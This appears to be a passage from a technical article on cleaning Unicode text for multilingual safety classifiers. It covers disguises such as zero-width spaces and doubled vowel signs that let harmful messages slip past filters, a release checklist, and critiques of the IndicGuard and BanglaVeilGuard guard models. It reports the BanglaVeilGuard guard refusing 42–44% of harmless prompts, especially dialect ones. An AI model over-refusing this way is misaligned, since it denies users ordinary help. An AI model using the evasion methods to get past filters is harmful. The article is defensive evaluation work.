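The researchers limit their claims to English and leave other scripts as an open question. The arrangement that worked best in English could be one of the worst for Hindi. Cleaning would damage nearly every Hindi message, disguised or not, so a model trained on Hindi as collected would receive text unlike its training data. Cleaning the training text in the same way would remove the mismatch, but the model could then distinguish "flower" from "fruit" only by context.

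### An order of steps for each language

A program that cleans text in several languages needs to identify the script and language before it removes anything. The following order is a proposal based on how the steps affect one another, and no published study has tested it as a whole.

1. Save the original message.
2. Convert older encodings, such as Zawgyi, to standard Unicode.
3. If direction controls reverse any letters, put the letters in the order that readers see, then remove the controls.
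4. Identify the main script of each word and the likely language of the message.
5. Remove invisible characters that the language doesn't need. Keep emoji sequences and the joiners that Unicode's rules or the language's own list of exceptions allow.
6. Apply NFC, or NFKC if the classifier's training text went through it.
7. Reduce a mark typed several times in a row to one, including vowel signs with their own width, and apply a limit based on ordinary text in that script.
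8. In words that mix scripts, replace known look-alikes with letters from the word's main script.
9. Apply any spelling rules that the developers also applied to the training text, then normalise again.
10. If needed, make another version by converting romanised text or restoring Arabic dots.

Invisible characters have to be removed before normalisation because an invisible character between two marks prevents normalisation from sorting them. Normalisation comes before the limit on marks because it puts some repeated marks next to each other. Step 4 should use account settings or earlier messages as well as the text, since disguised letters can mislead language detection.

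For example, someone might disguise फूल ("flower") by typing its vowel sign twice and putting a zero-width space before the last letter. Step 5 removes the space and step 7 removes the extra vowel sign, which restores the word. The English program would remove both vowel signs and produce फल ("fruit").

The spelling rules in step 9 can change a lot of ordinary text. *Multilingual Tokenization through the Lens of Indian Languages* (2025) tested a rule that replaces the dot for a nasal sound with the matching consonant, which would change हिंदी to हिन्दी. The rule changed 4.36% of the words in a test collection covering 17 languages and slightly reduced the number of tokens. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) added custom spelling rules for Indian languages to NFKC, and the average stayed at 2.1823 tokens per word. Neither study measured safety labels, and a stable token count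 doesn't show that the labels stay the same.

*The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* recommends documenting normalisation rules, because Persian text often mixes the Arabic and Persian forms of k and y. Without such a record, a later developer can't apply the same rules to new training data.

### Classifying both the original and the cleaned message

Even a careful cleaning program will sometimes remove something that affects the meaning. The operator can limit the damage by classifying both the original and the cleaned text, but has to decide what to do when the labels differ.

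Suppose an operator tests this on 200 unsafe and 10,000 safe messages.

| Version that the classifier flags | Unsafe messages flagged | Safe messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 140 | 300 |
| Cleaned | 156 | 320 |
| Both | 132 | 250 |
| Either or both | 164 | 370 |

The last row follows from the others:

*either or both* = *original* + *cleaned* − *both*

Flagging a message if the classifier flags either the original or the cleaned version catches 24 more unsafe messages than classifying only the original, but adds 70 false alarms, raising the false alarm rate from 3.0% to 3.7%. Compared with classifying only the cleaned version, it catches just 8 more unsafe messages and adds 50 false alarms.

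The overall rate does not show who receives the extra false alarms. A message that cleaning leaves unchanged should get the same label before and after. If cleaning changes 1,000 of the 10,000 safe messages, all 70 extra false alarms fall on those 1,000, which raises the false alarm rate for the people who wrote them by 7 percentage points. Many of these people may be using joiners or marks that the program wrongly removes.

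Another option is to act automatically only when the classifier flags both versions, and to send the others to a human reviewer. In this example, the reviewer would receive 152 messages, 32 of them unsafe. The reviewer should see the original as well as the cleaned version, in case cleaning changed the meaning.

Before adopting either policy, the operator should check whether lowering the threshold on the cleaned version alone works as well. If that catches more than 164 unsafe messages with 370 false alarms, classifying the original too isn't worthwhile.

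An operator could also count the changes that the cleaning program makes to each message, and send a message for review if it needed far more changes than ordinary messages in the same language. A high count alone shouldn't cause a message to be classified as unsafe, because people also disguise harmless posts.

### IndicGuard: many languages in one written form

Cleaning text can't add to what a classifier has learned. BanglaShield's classifier did badly on romanised Bangla until its developers included that form in the training data. A guard model can therefore cover many languages and still miss harmful messages when those languages are written in another form, such as romanised text.

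For example, *IndicGuard* (June 2026) used Google Translate to translate prompts and replies from Nemotron, an existing safety dataset, into ten languages, including Hindi, Bangla, Tamil and Urdu. This gave 25,007 training examples per language, covering general harms, harms specific to Indian culture, and attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards. *IndicGuard* then trained Google's four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on these examples using LoRA, a method that adds a small set of trainable values and leaves the original model unchanged.

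The F1 score for prompts averaged 0.88 across the ten languages and English. It ranged from 0.75 to 0.84 in six related languages, such as Nepali and Konkani, that the developers had left out of training. Much of what the model learned therefore carried over to other languages. The test and training examples came from the same dataset and translation process, so scores may be lower on messages that people write themselves.

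The construction process doesn't include romanised or code-mixed text. This fits the BanglaShield results, in which romanisation roughly doubled IndicGuard's miss rate.

The developers also report that IndicGuard never flagged a safe prompt in XSTest, but the prompts were probably mislabelled. XSTest is a set of English prompts, with 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous and unsafe ones for contrast. The developers' percentages fit a test in which 449 prompts were labelled unsafe and only one was labelled safe. The false alarm rate of 10.6% that BanglaShield measured in Bangla script is a better guide.

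To add other written forms to the training data, developers need safe and unsafe examples in each form, and native speakers should write at least some of the examples. The data should also include ordinary messages with joiners, full vowel marks and other features that the cleaning program checks.

### BanglaVeilGuard: six written forms and many wrongly blocked prompts

*BanglaVeilGuard*, from August 2026, combines training on several forms of Bangla with cleaning that keeps the original text. The forms are standard Bangla, romanised Bangla, romanised Bangla with English words, Bangla script with English words, misspelled Bangla and regional dialect. The developers used fixed rules to produce every form except standard Bangla and dialect.

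For each prompt, a program adds four kinds of information to the original text:

- a version with NFKC applied and zero-width characters removed
- Bangla equivalents of common romanised words
- a breakdown of the text by script
- a version with frequent informal spellings standardised

A small statistical classifier then uses short sequences of characters and words from all of these versions. Removing zero-width characters damages words like র‍্যাম in the cleaned version, but the classifier can still use the original spelling. It also receives a label naming the written form, which an operator would have to work out for each new message.

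The system refuses a prompt if its unsafe score is at least 0.43. Otherwise, it marks the prompt for review if no label has a probability above 0.55. In the experiments, nobody reviewed those prompts. The chatbot never received them, and the user got a fixed refusal or a request for clarification.

Placing this system in front of three chatbots cut the attack success rate from between 93.8% and 100% to 6.3%. But it also led to refusals of 42% to 44% of harmless prompts. The study reports a test of 354 prompts, but the percentages for these chatbots fit a subset of 186. The percentages for TituLLM, a Bangla model that never refused anything by itself, imply the following counts.

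| Decision | Unsafe prompts (96) | Harmless prompts (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 85 | 18 |
| Review | 5 | 20 |
| Allow | 6 | 52 |

Blocking the uncertain prompts stopped 5 more unsafe ones but also 20 harmless ones. Sending those 25 prompts to a person or a larger model for review could have stopped most of the unsafe ones while blocking fewer harmless ones.

The starting attack success rates are probably too high. The scoring program counted any answer to an unsafe prompt as a successful attack unless it found a phrase typical of refusals. The researchers also cut off the chatbot Claude Opus 4.8's replies at 128 tokens, which may have removed some refusals. For TituLLM, the fall to 6.3% measures how many unsafe prompts the system blocked, not how much harmful help it prevented.

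The system blocked harmless prompts most often when they were in dialect. It blocked 11 of 15 harmless dialect prompts sent to TituLLM, compared with 5 of 15 in standard Bangla. The samples are small, and the dialect prompts came from a hate speech dataset while the others came from chatbot safety tests, so dialect may not be the only cause. Even so, an operator should collect many more harmless examples from dialect speakers before releasing such a system to them.

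The experiments don't include a classifier that receives only the original prompt, so they can't show how much the cleaned versions helped compared with training on six forms.

### A release checklist

Before releasing a repaired classifier, the developer should:

1. Record the versions of the classifier, tokeniser, cleaning rules and Unicode data.
2. Run the cleaning program on ordinary messages in every language, count how many it changes, and have native speakers check a sample of the changes.
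3. Run the matched sets with and without cleaning, and report the miss rate and false alarm rate separately for each language and written form.
4. Run the separate test of ordinary writing with joiners, vowel marks, dialect and informal spelling.
5. Test at least one kind of alteration that appears in neither the training data nor the cleaning rules.
6. Give native speakers the cleaning rules and ask them to write new disguised messages that other speakers can still read.
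7. Compare each message's label with the previous release, and check the flips in both directions.
8. Hold the release if the false alarm rate in any language exceeds a limit set before the tests.

Testing on known alterations can't replace step 5. If the developer writes a rule for zero-width spaces and then tests only zero-width spaces, a good score shows that the rule works but not whether the classifier will catch the next disguise. The developer can set one alteration aside at the start, such as doubled tone marks in Thai, and add it to the training data only after the test. The developer then needs to set aside a different alteration for the next release.

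The developer should repeat the tests after changing the tokeniser, even if everything else stays the same. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 language models with the same design, starting values and mix of data but different tokenisers. They tested the models on about 5,000 questions, many of them altered, in English, Chinese, Persian, Italian and Turkish. Some models handled the alterations better than others, and typing errors and similar noise harmed performance more in the other languages than in English. The models were also trained on different amounts of text, because the researchers fixed the number of training tokens and some tokenisers fit more text into each token. The questions covered general knowledge, mathematics and science, so the results can't be used to predict how a new tokeniser will change a safety classifier's miss rate.

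Unicode updates also require new tests. The Unicode Consortium warns that its look-alike data can change between versions and that developers must recompute any stored skeletons when they update. An update can also change the rules for grapheme clusters, as version 15.1 did for Devanagari, so a program that alters one cluster in ten may produce different test texts from the same messages. Programming languages often include their own copy of the Unicode data, so a routine software update can change how a cleaning program works even if nobody edits its rules.
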